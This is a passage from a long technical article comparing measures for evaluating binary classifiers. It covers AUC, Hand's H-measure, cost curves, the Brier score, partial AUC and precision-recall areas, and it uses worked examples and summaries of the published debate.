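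The R guide compares linear discriminant analysis with nearest neighbours on 221 women, 74 of whom had diabetes. The two methods made 49 and 50 errors. Their H values were .480 and .371 under the default ratio of about .5, and .440 and .346 when both kinds of error were treated as equally serious. Linear discriminant analysis therefore had the higher H under both ratios, although the error counts at a single threshold were almost equal.

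*Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (Tatti, 2021) gives algorithms for classifiers in continuous use that update both measures as cases are added or removed, without recomputing everything. An operator monitoring a computer network for faults could use these algorithms to notice when a classifier starts to deteriorate.

### How often do the two measures disagree?

Hand's first example uses three artificial curves:

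| | First curve | Second curve | Third curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | .50 | .75 | .75 |
| Area under the hull | .75 | .75 | .75 |
| H | .348 | .293 | .286 |

The curve with the smallest AUC has the largest H. Its values match those of the hormone example with equal classes, in which a test with an area of .50 is still useful. Taking the hull first makes the three areas equal, but the values of H still differ. The problem with the weights is clearest in the second and third curves, where the AUC puts a weight of about .7 on equal costs for the second and none for the third.

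In another example, Hand fitted two logistic regressions to real data on a small set of bank customers, to predict which would turn out to be good or bad. One used age, children, other dependants and whether the customer had a phone, and the other used the value of the home, the mortgage and various outgoings. The first had an AUC of .567 and an H of .038, the second an AUC of .591 and an H of .035. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders, but both models are barely better than chance and Hand gives no standard errors, so a difference of .003 in H is weak evidence that the bank should choose the first model.

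In 2010 Hand gave a medical example with larger differences. The data covered 846 women, 65 of whom had osteoporosis, and recorded nine simple facts about each, such as age, height and past fractures. Hand fitted a logistic regression to every possible combination of these facts, 511 models in all. The correlation between AUC and H across the models was only .58. The model with the highest AUC (.694) had an H of .062, while the model with the highest H (.084) had an AUC of .645. The first model's curve lies above the second's except in a small stretch near the bottom left corner, and that stretch is enough to reverse their order on H.

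The AUC gave the most weight to thresholds at which a miss is about 55 times as bad as a false alarm in the first model and about 28 times as bad in the second. These figures support Hand's complaint that the yardstick changes. But the H-measure in this example used Beta(2,2), which peaks where the two errors are equally bad. That is an odd assumption for a questionnaire meant to find women who need further tests, and Hand says it would be reasonable to weight misses more heavily here. The 2012 default would put the peak where a miss is 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The example shows that the choice of measure can change the choice of model, but not that the model with the larger H would serve these women better.

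### Earlier discoveries

Hilden had found a fault of this kind in the AUC before Hand did. In *The Area under the ROC Curve and Its Competitors* (1991), he called the AUC an inconsistent criterion, because two tests can have different areas even though using one or the other makes no difference to patients. For example, giving tied scores to all the cases within each segment of classifier A's hull raises its area from .80 to .88 but doesn't change the lowest expected loss at any prevalence or cost. Hilden proposed a family of measures that one can calculate from the ROC curve after agreeing on how to measure the regret that diagnostic uncertainty causes. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later acknowledged this work and said they had not known of it in 2009.

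They also credit Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen with deriving the H-measure earlier, in a more general form and from the opposite direction. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) started from the accuracy of probabilities and asked which losses are proper. A loss is proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the true probability. Building on results from the 1960s onwards, they showed that every proper loss is a weighted average of misclassification losses over different relative costs. Choosing a proper loss is therefore the same as choosing weights on c.

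Equal weights give squared error, the basis of the Brier score. The weights behind log-loss, which logistic regression minimises, grow without limit towards both ends of the cost scale. Beta(2,2) weights give a less familiar loss. If d is the distance between the score and the truth, so that d is 1 − s for a positive with score s and s for a negative, the loss is

2d³ − 1.5d⁴.

Buja and colleagues recommend choosing weights that peak near the trade-offs between false alarms and misses that matter to the user, and they tested the idea on a larger version of the diabetes data. A model fitted with weights concentrated where false alarms are much worse than misses beat ordinary logistic regression when a false alarm was 19 times as bad as a miss. It did slightly worse when the two errors were equally bad.

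#### Is the H-measure proper?

Hand and Anagnostopoulos answer that the question makes sense only for the loss behind the measure. They show that this loss is strictly proper for any weights that are positive everywhere on the scale. Their proof sets the threshold on the score itself, at 1 − c, as a user who trusted the probabilities would. If the true probability is η and the score is q, the expected loss changes with q at a rate of (q − η) times the weight at that threshold, so it falls until q reaches η and rises afterwards.

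The version that Hand calculated in 2009 instead uses the thresholds on the hull that worked best on the test data. Like the lower envelope of a cost curve, it ignores poor calibration. Squaring classifier A's scores leaves this H at .48, so a high H calculated from the hull doesn't show that the probabilities are well calibrated. If we set the thresholds from the scores, A's H is only .24, and squaring the scores lowers it to .19. Part of the gap between .48 and .24 arises because the test set has only ten cases, so the best thresholds partly reflect luck.

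### What is arbitrary in the H-measure?

Hand calls the choice of Beta(2,2) arbitrary. There is no argument for using the beta family in particular, or for setting both parameters to 2 rather than 3. Setting them equal avoids assuming which error is worse, but it treats a miss and a false alarm alike even in problems where hardly anyone would. The 2012 default replaces that choice with another convention, that errors on the rarer class are more serious.

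The scaling of the costs is a less visible choice. The average holds the sum of the two costs constant as c varies, which is reasonable if that sum is unrelated to c. Suppose a false alarm always costs one phone call and only the cost of a miss is uncertain. The sum then rises with c, so Beta(2,2) beliefs about c lead to an average with Beta(2,1) weights, which count expensive misses much more heavily. Hand's general formula allows the sum to vary with c, but the default doesn't.

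Hand replies that any average over unknown costs requires some choice of weights, and that arbitrary weights are much less harmful than weights that change with the classifier being measured. Two researchers may disagree about the weights, but each can still compare classifiers fairly.

This defence assumes that costs, rather than false positive rates, should stay fixed, and Hand admits that one can't generally fix everything. The AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate for every classifier, so its cost weights vary between classifiers. The H-measure fixes the cost weights, so the distribution of false positive rates varies instead. With classes of equal size and Beta(2,2) cost weights, the H-measure's average for classifier A uses a false positive rate of 0 for 26% of the weight, .2 for 48% and .6 for 26%. For B it uses 0 for 10% and .2 for 90%.

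Hand gives priority to misclassification costs because they are part of the problem, whereas the user chooses the false positive rate. Switching to a different test doesn't make a missed cancer less harmful, but a doctor can reasonably accept more false alarms from one test than from another if doing so catches many more cancers. The argument is convincing when users can set their thresholds freely. It has less force when a regulator has capped the false positive rate or a clinic has a fixed number of appointments, because that limit is then also part of the problem.

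## Is the area under the curve defensible after all?

The area under the curve (AUC) is a defensible measure of how well scores rank cases, as Hand agrees. Whether it also measures classification loss fairly depends on how users set their thresholds. Hand's proof that the AUC weights costs differently for each classifier assumes that users always find the threshold with the lowest loss. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied that this assumption is too optimistic. They showed that under another rule for setting thresholds, expected loss falls linearly as the AUC rises, with the same distribution of costs for every classifier. Hand and his co-author Christoforos Anagnostopoulos accept the result but doubt that many people set thresholds that way.

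### Calling a random share of cases positive

Flach and colleagues give two reasons why a user may miss the best threshold. The user may never have heard of ROC curves, and a threshold that was best on one set of cases may not be best on the next. Classifier A's best threshold for equal classes and costs, .58, is based on only ten cases.

They therefore consider a user who picks one case at random and uses its score as the threshold. With many cases, this is the same as choosing at random what share of cases to call positive, with every share from none to all equally likely.

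The result is easy to prove when the classes are equally large and both errors cost the same. Half the time, the chosen case is a positive. On average half the positives score above it, so the expected TPR is 1/2. The expected FPR is the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive, which is 1 − AUC. The other half of the time, the chosen case is a negative, the expected TPR is AUC and the expected FPR is 1/2. Averaging the two gives

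mean TPR = 1/4 + AUC/2 and mean FPR = 3/4 − AUC/2.

The error rate is half the miss rate plus half the false positive rate, so its mean is

½(3/4 − AUC/2) + ½(3/4 − AUC/2) = .75 − .5 × AUC.

That is .35 for classifier A and .33 for classifier B. We can check this by counting errors as each classifier calls more of its ten cases positive:

| Cases called positive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
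|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Errors of B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A share such as .25 falls between two columns, and a user can reach it by tossing a coin to decide the third case. The average over all shares therefore gives the two end columns half weight. It comes to 3.5 errors in ten for A and 3.3 for B, matching the formula. Flach and colleagues also give a small-sample version that weights all eleven columns equally, which yields 4/11, or .364, for A and .345 for B. The difference between this version and the simpler formula shrinks toward zero as the test set grows.

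The errors need not cost the same. Because the user sets the threshold without regard to the relative cost c, the expected loss at each threshold changes in a straight line with c, and only the average value of c matters. Any distribution of c with a mean of .5 gives the same answer, including one in which all values are equally likely. At prevalence π, and with losses doubled so that they match the error rate when c is .5, the expected loss is

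2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2.

In this formula, the distribution of costs does not depend on the classifier. The formula also uses the area under the ROC curve itself, including any parts that fall below its convex hull, whereas Hand's derivation strictly applies to the area under the hull.

Choosing thresholds at random causes many avoidable errors, though. If the classes are equal in size and a classifier ranks every positive above every negative, the best threshold produces no errors, but this rule produces an average error rate of 25% because the user often calls far too many or too few cases positive.

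It is hard to think of anyone who sets thresholds like this on purpose. The nearest realistic case is a clinic whose budget limits how many patients it can follow up, but isn't yet known. The budget then determines the share of positive calls, regardless of how serious each kind of error is, but all shares from 0 to 100% are still unlikely to be equally plausible.

### A measure for each threshold rule

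A year later, the same three researchers included this result in a more general framework in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012). They argue that the expected loss of a set of scores depends on both the costs users will face and the rule they use to turn those costs into a threshold. If all values of c are equally likely, each rule leads to a familiar measure. The table applies six of their rules to our classifiers, with equal classes. We know B's ranking but not its scores, so we can't calculate its loss under rules that use the scores.

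| Rule | What the user calls positive | Expected loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Scores above .50, whatever the costs | Error rate | .30 | |
| Score-uniform | Scores above a random number from 0 to 1 | Mean absolute error | .375 | |
| Score-driven | Scores above 1 − c | Brier score | .194 | |
| Rate-uniform | A random share of cases | π(1 − π)(1 − 2AUC) + 1/2 | .35 | .33 |
| Rate-driven | A share c of cases | π(1 − π)(1 − 2AUC) + 1/3 | .183 | .163 |
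| Optimal | Whatever gives the lowest loss at c | Area under the cost curve | .133 | .080 |

The rate-uniform rule is the 2011 rule, with its formula written more briefly. In the last row, expected loss equals the area under the cost curve only when the classes are the same size. At other prevalences, expected loss is the refinement loss of the hull, meaning the Brier score that remains after replacing each score with the share of positives in its hull segment.

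Expected loss depends on the AUC under two rules for choosing what share of cases to call positive. One rule draws the share at random. The other, the rate-driven rule, sets it equal to c, the fraction of the combined cost of the two errors that comes from misses, so a user with a c of .7 calls the top 70% of cases positive. The rate-driven rule is less arbitrary and lowers the expected loss by exactly 1/6 for every classifier, but it is still crude. When c is .9, the user calls 90% of cases positive even if only half are positive and the classifier separates them perfectly. With equal classes, a perfect ranking therefore still has an expected loss of 1/12. A user who knows c could instead ignore the classifier and give every case whichever label has the lower expected cost. With equal classes, that policy has an expected loss of 1/4, and the rate-driven rule beats it only if the AUC is above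 two thirds.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also found a direct link between the AUC and the Brier score. Suppose we replace a classifier's scores with evenly spaced ones between 0 and 1, keeping the cases in the same order. In a large sample, calling every score above 1 − c positive then means calling a share c of cases positive, so the Brier score equals the rate-driven loss. The two are close even with ten cases. If we rescore classifier A's cases as .95, .85 and so on down to .05, its Brier score is .1825, compared with .1833 from the formula. A's own scores give .194, so a user who took them at face value would have done slightly better by keeping only their order.

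#### When the rule reverses the ranking

One of their examples compares two models on the same test data:

| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | .791 | .671 |
| Expected loss, fixed threshold of .5 | .510 | .375 |
| Expected loss, score-driven | .328 | .231 |
| Expected loss, rate-driven | .188 | .248 |
| Expected loss, optimal | .095 | .209 |

Naive Bayes ranks the cases better than the tree, but its scores are poor probabilities. The tree is therefore the better choice for users who treat the scores as probabilities. Users who set thresholds by rank should choose naive Bayes, which gives them a lower expected loss than the tree does under any of these four rules. The AUC and the Brier score favor different models because they measure performance under different uses of the scores.

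Which rule is feasible depends on what the user will know. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend accuracy if the threshold is already fixed. For a user who will learn the costs before classifying anything, they recommend the Brier score if the scores are well calibrated, the area under the cost curve if a reliable hull can supply the best thresholds, and the AUC if neither the scores nor the hull can be trusted. They also regard the AUC as an option when the user will never learn the costs, but admit that this hardly ever happens.

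This argument defends the AUC only when validation samples are small or unreliable. A hospital with thousands of validation cases can calibrate its scores or estimate a good convex hull, and on this advice it should then use another measure. Even for small or unreliable samples, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider graphs more powerful than any single number, because a graph lets the user keep several classifiers until the costs are known.

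### The area under the cost curve, or H?

Users who can find the best threshold still have to choose between the area under the cost curve and Hand's H-measure. Flach and colleagues point out that H is the same area with two changes, then rescaled so that higher is better. When the classes are equal and every c has the same weight, the areas of .133 and .080 become H values of .47 and .68. Flach and colleagues prefer the original area because they find neither change well justified.

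The first change is the Beta(2,2) distribution, which Hand himself called arbitrary. Flach and colleagues reply that equal weights are no more arbitrary and keep the cost lines straight, so the measure appears as an ordinary area on the graph, whereas Beta(2,2) turns the lines into curves. This is a good argument about convenience, but it doesn't answer Hand's point that someone who knows the problem can usually rule out extreme cost ratios.

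The second change has larger consequences. H averages over c at a known prevalence, while the area under the cost curve averages over PC(+), which already combines prevalence and cost. Hand thinks a measure of loss has to depend on prevalence. Flach and colleagues disagree, because an average over PC(+) is also an average loss and does not depend on prevalence.

At a prevalence of 10%, classifier A does better than B on H with its 2009 default, by .41 to .32, but B does better on the area under the cost curve at every prevalence. That area gives every PC(+) the same weight, which is also an assumption about costs. At a prevalence of 10%, half of the weight falls where c is above .9, so the user must think it as likely as not that a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1%, the figure is 99 times. That may be reasonable for a rare cancer but not for a rare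 kind of spam. Hand and Anagnostopoulos moved some way toward this weighting in 2012, when they put the peak of their new default at a PC(+) of .5.

If the prevalence is known, it makes sense to use it and average over plausible costs. Averaging over PC(+) is more convenient when a classifier will be used on many different populations.

### What Hand and Anagnostopoulos concede

In *Notes on the H-measure*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that the 2011 derivation is correct but question why anyone would want the average it produces. If the threshold does not depend on the cost, only the average cost matters, and a user who knows the average cost can look for the threshold that suits it. With classes of equal size and an average c of .5, classifier A has an error rate of .20 at its best threshold, compared with .35 at a random one. For classifier B the figures are .10 and .33. The error rates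 of .20 and .10 are optimistic because we chose the thresholds using the same ten cases, but a threshold chosen with some care should still beat a random one.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos's second objection is to weighting every share of positive calls equally. They regard equal weights as a strong assumption that people make without noticing, though one might defend them as a way to express ignorance. Their example is Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million. A doctor screening for it may not know how many people the clinic can examine, but certainly doesn't want to flag 90% of the population.

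The error counts for A and B show how such an assumption can decide a comparison. The two classifiers make the same number of errors unless the user calls two, six or seven of the ten cases positive. A makes fewer errors at two, and B makes fewer at six and seven. B's larger area therefore comes entirely from workloads of more than half the cases. A is the better choice for a clinic that can follow up only one patient in five.

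#### Quotas and independent decisions

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the AUC as coherent for screening problems in which an outside limit fixes the share of cases that someone can investigate. A team that knows its quota should compare the classifiers at that quota, so an average such as the AUC is useful only while the quota is unknown.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos think most classification problems are different because each decision is independent of the others. If surgery is worthwhile for a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, it remains worthwhile no matter how many other patients have a higher chance. The doctor needs a threshold on the probability, so Hand and Anagnostopoulos's objection to thresholds that depend on the classifier applies.

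The distinction is sound, but many real problems are mixed. A hospital may want to operate on every patient whose predicted probability is above 10% but have too few surgeons. Its threshold is 10% when demand is low and depends on the number of operating slots when demand is high. Neither the AUC nor H describes that situation well.

#### Is there a mathematical disagreement?

Neither side disputes the other's algebra. Under optimal thresholds, the AUC (strictly, the area under the hull) is an average loss whose cost weights vary with the classifier, while under thresholds set by a random share the weights are the same for every classifier. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also defend Hand against some of his readers. They found a widespread belief in machine learning that the AUC is fundamentally flawed, and called this a misinterpretation of papers that had objected to it only under optimal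 thresholds. They thank Hand for suggesting that their 2011 result might hold for more general cost distributions, which it does.

Two disagreements remain. The first is about how people will set thresholds, a question of fact that a hospital can settle for its own purposes by asking the doctors who will use the scores. The second is about whether to fix the distribution of the relative cost, of PC(+), or of the share of cases called positive when we compare classifiers. We can't settle this with a theorem, because the answer depends on which of these quantities is set by circumstances and which the user can change.

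### Ranking without a threshold

A simpler defence of the AUC makes no claim about misclassification costs. Flach and colleagues note that the AUC is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, and that this means the same thing for every classifier, so the AUC is coherent as a measure of ranking. Hand and Anagnostopoulos agree, and object only to treating separation of the classes as classification performance.

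Ranking is sometimes the whole task. Suppose a radiologist will read all of the day's scans but wants to see the urgent ones first, and sorts them by score. There is no threshold, and nobody goes unexamined. Each ill patient waits behind, on average,

(1 − AUC) × n₋

healthy ones, where n₋ is the number of healthy patients. With five healthy patients, that is 1 under classifier A and .8 under B. Ill patients also wait behind one another, but that adds the same amount to their average wait under any ranking. If harm grows in proportion to waiting time, the classifier with the larger AUC does less harm.

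This works because each extra place in the queue counts equally. If long waits are disproportionately dangerous, the average isn't enough, and it matters that classifier A leaves one ill patient behind three healthy ones, whereas B never puts more than one healthy patient ahead of an ill one. If only the first few scans will be read before a shift ends, the order at the top matters most, but the AUC gives that part of the list no special weight.

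### How often do AUC and H disagree?

In Hand's osteoporosis example, the correlation between AUC and H across 511 models was only .58, which suggests that the choice of measure often matters. But those models were close variants of one another, and none separated the patients well. When classifiers differ more, comparisons between them depend less on the measure.

The clearest comparison comes from credit scoring, where researchers ranked 41 classification methods on eight sets of loan data by AUC and by H with Beta(2,2) weights, then averaged each method's rank over the data sets. The same method, a weighted average of many models, came first under both measures, with an average rank of 7.3 on each. No method's average rank differed by more than 2.2 places between the two. Random forests moved from 14.7 under AUC to 12.8 under H, and logistic regression from 20.1 to 19.0. A researcher who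 wants to know which methods tend to do well on loan data would therefore learn much the same from either measure.

However, averages over data sets can conceal reversals on individual ones, and a bank has to choose a model for its own customers. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) shows the same contrast in a comparison of four anomaly detection methods under AUC and other measures, not including H. The methods' average ranks were similar under AUC and most of the alternatives, and the paper concluded that AUC is not a particularly bad choice for such comparisons, but it described the correlations between the measures as "disturbing".

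Software engineers have also used both measures to evaluate programs that predict which parts of a system contain faults. In *Evaluating software defect prediction performance*, Li, Lessmann and Baesens (2019) found that the results depended heavily on the measure and the statistical test. The H values were more spread out than the AUC values, but this alone doesn't show that H is better at telling classifiers apart, because the two measures have different scales and H's sampling error may also be larger. Direct comparisons are scarce partly because few researchers report H. Of the 40 earlier studies that Li and colleagues tabulated, 24 used AUC and one used H.

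The best model on a single data set changes more often when the alternative to AUC also measures calibration. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical prediction tasks, ranked models on 48 two-class data sets. The model with the highest AUC was not the best by Brier score on 26 of them (54%), and was not the best by log-loss on 28 (58%). Some of these changes may be between models that were almost tied. Still, in the terms of the 2012 scheme, a user who treats the scores as probabilities and one who uses only their order would often choose different models.

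### Quotas, ranges and current practice

Recent work mostly accepts both the defense of the AUC and Hand's objection to it. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend the AUC when users must choose a fixed number of cases but don't yet know the number. They add that such quotas make sense only if at least that many people would benefit from being chosen. When each case is decided independently, they agree with Hand, because the AUC makes the weight of each error depend on a model trained to predict outcomes.

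They are also dissatisfied with H because its beta distribution needs a setting for how widely the costs are spread, and they doubt that practitioners can choose or justify one. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise calls H too complex for general use when costs are poorly defined or vary widely. This criticism challenges H's purpose, since Hand designed it for users who do not know their costs, although its default settings let them use it without specifying any.

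Flores and colleagues propose asking only for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds and weighting every threshold in between equally. The resulting bounded Brier score is easy to compute. One first raises every score below the range to its lower end, lowers every score above the range to its upper end, and takes the average squared error. One then subtracts the error that perfect predictions would have after the same adjustment, and divides the difference by the width of the range.

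They tried it on models that predict breast cancer, for which guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk of somewhere between 1.66% and 3%:

| Model | AUC | Brier score | Bounded Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .601 | .0263 | .000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | .606 | .0263 | .000662 |
| XGBoost (combined decision trees) | .574 | .0263 | .000662 |
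| XGBoost trained around a 2% threshold | .591 | .0415 | .000545 |

The last model has neither the highest AUC nor a good Brier score, but its average loss is 18% lower than the others' over the range of thresholds that doctors use. It had an advantage because its training targeted a threshold in that range, but a clinic that knows its range can train a model the same way. If the clinic had ranked the four models by AUC, it would have rejected this one.

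Such measures are still rare. Flores and colleagues used an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify which evaluation measures appeared in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At the two general conferences, more than half of the papers on two-class problems reported accuracy, and AUC came second. At the health conference, AUC came first. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score, log-loss or a similar measure, even though these measures suit what Flores and colleagues consider the most common situation, where decisions are independent and the threshold is uncertain.

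## What if positives are rare or false alarms must be very few?

When positives are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if its AUC is close to 1, because even a small FPR produces many false alarms when there are many negatives. Researchers who need few false alarms often measure only the left end of the ROC curve, where the FPR is low. Others use precision, the share of positive calls that are right. Researchers disagree about whether the area under a precision-recall curve is a better measure than the AUC when positives are rare.

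### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a filter checks a million messages, 100 of them harmful, and has a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%. It catches 90 harmful messages and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged messages are harmful. Yet if the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow normal distributions with equal spread, the ROC curve through this point has an AUC of .995.

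Hand and colleagues give a similar example from card fraud. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, even a system with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% will flag 999 legitimate payments in 100,000 transactions while catching 99 of the 100 frauds, so 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

A positive call multiplies the odds that a case is positive by TPR/FPR. For half the alarms to be right, this ratio must equal the number of negatives per positive, which is 9,999 for the messages. With a TPR of 90%, the filter could flag only about one harmless message in 11,000. Under the same two normal distributions, the ratio reaches 9,999 only at a threshold where the filter catches 36 of the 100 harmful messages and raises 36 false alarms.

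Ten thousand false alarms may be acceptable if each one triggers a quick automatic check, but probably not if a person has to read every flagged message.

### Measuring the left end of the curve

The simplest remedy is to report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1%. A user who can tolerate that FPR then knows what share of the positives the classifier should be expected to catch. This leaves out the rest of the curve, so two classifiers with the same TPR at an FPR of 1% may have very different TPRs at 0.1%. The estimate is also noisy because only a few negatives determine the threshold. With 200 negatives, for example, an FPR of 1% means two false alarms. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms.

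The partial area uses more of the curve. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a chosen limit a. Since it can't exceed a, researchers often rescale it with a formula by Donna McClish:

rescaled area = ½ [1 + (partial area − a²/2)/(a − a²/2)].

A classifier on the chance diagonal then gets .5 and a perfect one gets 1. Up to an FPR of .2, classifier A has a partial area of .08 and classifier B has .04, which rescale to .67 and .56. A is ahead at this limit, although B has the larger full area. At a limit of .4, both have a partial area of .24, and at any higher limit B is ahead. Because the ranking depends on the limit, someone who chooses the limit after seeing the curves can choose which classifier ranks higher.

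Rescaling can also make a weak result look strong. With a limit of 1%, a rescaled area of .80 means the classifier catches only about 60% of positives on average over that range. A reader used to ordinary AUCs might expect more.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, advise changing the limit only by factors of ten, so that results from different studies stay comparable. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, consider a single clinically relevant threshold more practical than a partial area. They also describe a problem with the full area when false alarms are few. In their study of CT scans for bowel polyps, radiologists working without computer assistance gave false-positive scores to a median of two out of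 107 patients. The data were bunched in the lower left of the graph, so the curve-fitting method had to extrapolate the rest, and most of the AUC came from a region with no data.

A logarithmic FPR axis enlarges the low end without cutting off the rest. The range from 0.1% to 1% becomes as wide as the range from 10% to 100%, whereas on an ordinary axis it takes up less than a hundredth of the width. The chance diagonal becomes a curve that stays near the bottom until the right-hand end, unless the other axis is logarithmic too, in which case it remains straight.

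A logarithmic axis can't show an FPR of 0, where classifier A finds its first two positives. The lowest nonzero FPR a test set can produce is one divided by its number of negatives, so curves from larger test sets start further left. Richardson and colleagues object to areas computed on this scale for that reason. Fixing both ends of the range avoids the problem. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes the area between FPRs of .1% and 10% on a logarithmic axis, because the TPR at a single FPR is too noisy. Half of this measure's weight falls below an FPR of 1%, compared with 9% for an ordinary partial area over the same range.

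### Precision and recall

Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of positive calls. Recall is another name for sensitivity. With prevalence π,

precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR).

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A classifier with no skill has equal true and false positive rates, so the formula gives it a precision of π, the prevalence, at every recall. The baseline is therefore a horizontal line at π, whereas on a ROC graph it is the diagonal. If one case in a hundred is positive, the baseline is .01, and a precision of .30 is 30 times the precision of guessing.

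The usual estimate of the area under this curve is average precision. We go down the ranking, note the precision each time we reach a positive, and take the mean. Classifier A's positives are in places 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/5 + 5/8)/5 = .835. The table also shows the result of replacing each negative with ten copies:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | No skill |
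|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, either test set | .80 | .84 | .50 |
| Average precision, 5 positives and 5 negatives | .84 | .81 | .50 |
| Average precision, 5 positives and 50 negatives | .53 | .40 | .09 |

A has a higher average precision than B even when the classes are the same size, because A has two positives at the top of its ranking and B has only one. The extra negatives widen the gap.

Straight lines between points on a precision-recall graph can badly overstate precision. On data with 50 negatives, classifier A has a recall of .4 and a precision of 1 at threshold .82, and a recall of .8 and a precision of .29 at threshold .58. A user who tosses a fair coin for each case to choose between these thresholds gets, on average, three hits and five false alarms. The resulting precision is about .38 at a recall of .6, but a straight line would put the precision at .64.

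### Is the precision-recall curve better when positives are rare?

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that readers easily misjudge a ROC curve when negatives are numerous. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. One classifier had a TPR of .5 at an FPR of .16. This meant 500 hits in both sets, but 160 false alarms in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve stayed the same. A second classifier had the same AUC of .8 but ranked more positives near the top, and it had the larger area under the precision-recall curve in both sets.

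They then tested programs that look for microRNA genes, which encode small regulatory molecules, on 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates from a worm's genome. The program RNAmicro had the highest AUC, .886, but an area of only .054 under the precision-recall curve. MiRFinder had an AUC of .772 and a precision-recall area of .106. Both precision-recall areas are well above the baseline of .008, but a biologist could tell from them that most of the predicted genes will be false, and could not tell that from an AUC of .886.

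Richardson and colleagues accept that precision falls as positives become rarer, but reject the conclusion that the ROC curve hides poor performance. In their simulations, the precision-recall areas of three classifiers changed drastically as the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%, while the AUCs did not. They show one ROC point with a precision of .87 when a tenth of the cases are positive and .39 when a hundredth are. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the precision from that point. They also tried to remove the effect of prevalence from the precision-recall area by subtracting the baseline, dividing by it, or rescaling, but none of these worked because the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. Precision-recall areas from data sets with different prevalences are therefore not comparable.

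A real example is predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. An advanced model beat a simple one by only .89 to .87 on AUC, but by .74 to .65 on precision-recall area. Randomly resampling the negatives to balance the classes left the AUC unchanged, so imbalance didn't cause the small gap in AUC. The models differed by .07 in partial area up to an FPR of .1. Precision-recall area and partial area separated the models more clearly because both give more weight to the top of the ranking.

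One of their experiments also shows an advantage of precision. When they made negatives more common by adding copies of the lowest-scoring one, the AUC rose towards 1 but the precision-recall area didn't change. Likewise, adding 45 negatives that score below .10 to classifier A's test set raises its AUC from .80 to .98 but leaves its average precision at .835. Richardson and colleagues regard the higher AUC as correct, because the task has become easier. But a developer could add such trivial negatives to raise a classifier's AUC, or its TPR at a fixed FPR, without improving the list of cases that anyone will examine.

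#### Which mistakes count most?

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how the two areas differ. If we set the threshold at each positive's score in turn and average over the positives,

AUC = 1 − mean of FPR,

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of (FPR / share of cases flagged).

Dividing by the share of cases flagged makes false alarms near the top of the ranking count more. Classifier A ranks a negative scored .80 directly above a positive scored .70, and a negative scored .45 directly above a positive scored .35. Swapping either pair raises its AUC by .04. Swapping the upper pair raises its average precision by .05, but swapping the lower pair raises it by only .02.

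McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the use, not on how rare positives are. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list matters, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend the AUC when misses do great harm, because the threshold will then be low. They also recommend it when nobody knows how the model will be used, because the AUC weights every correction equally. But equal weighting is also an assumption about use, and Hand's objection to the AUC's hidden cost weights still applies.

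They also warn that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. The researchers repeatedly made 15 slightly shuffled versions of the ranking and kept the best one. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking within both groups, but choosing by precision-recall area improved it only in the group with more positives and worsened it in the other. On four real data sets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences but showed the same bias when the prevalences differed more.

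Even so, the belief that rare positives call for the precision-recall area is widespread. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that state it, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still warns that the AUC can mislead when classes are very unequal in size, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUC for a narrower and better reason, that its method has to limit the share of detections that are false.

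#### How noisy are the two areas?

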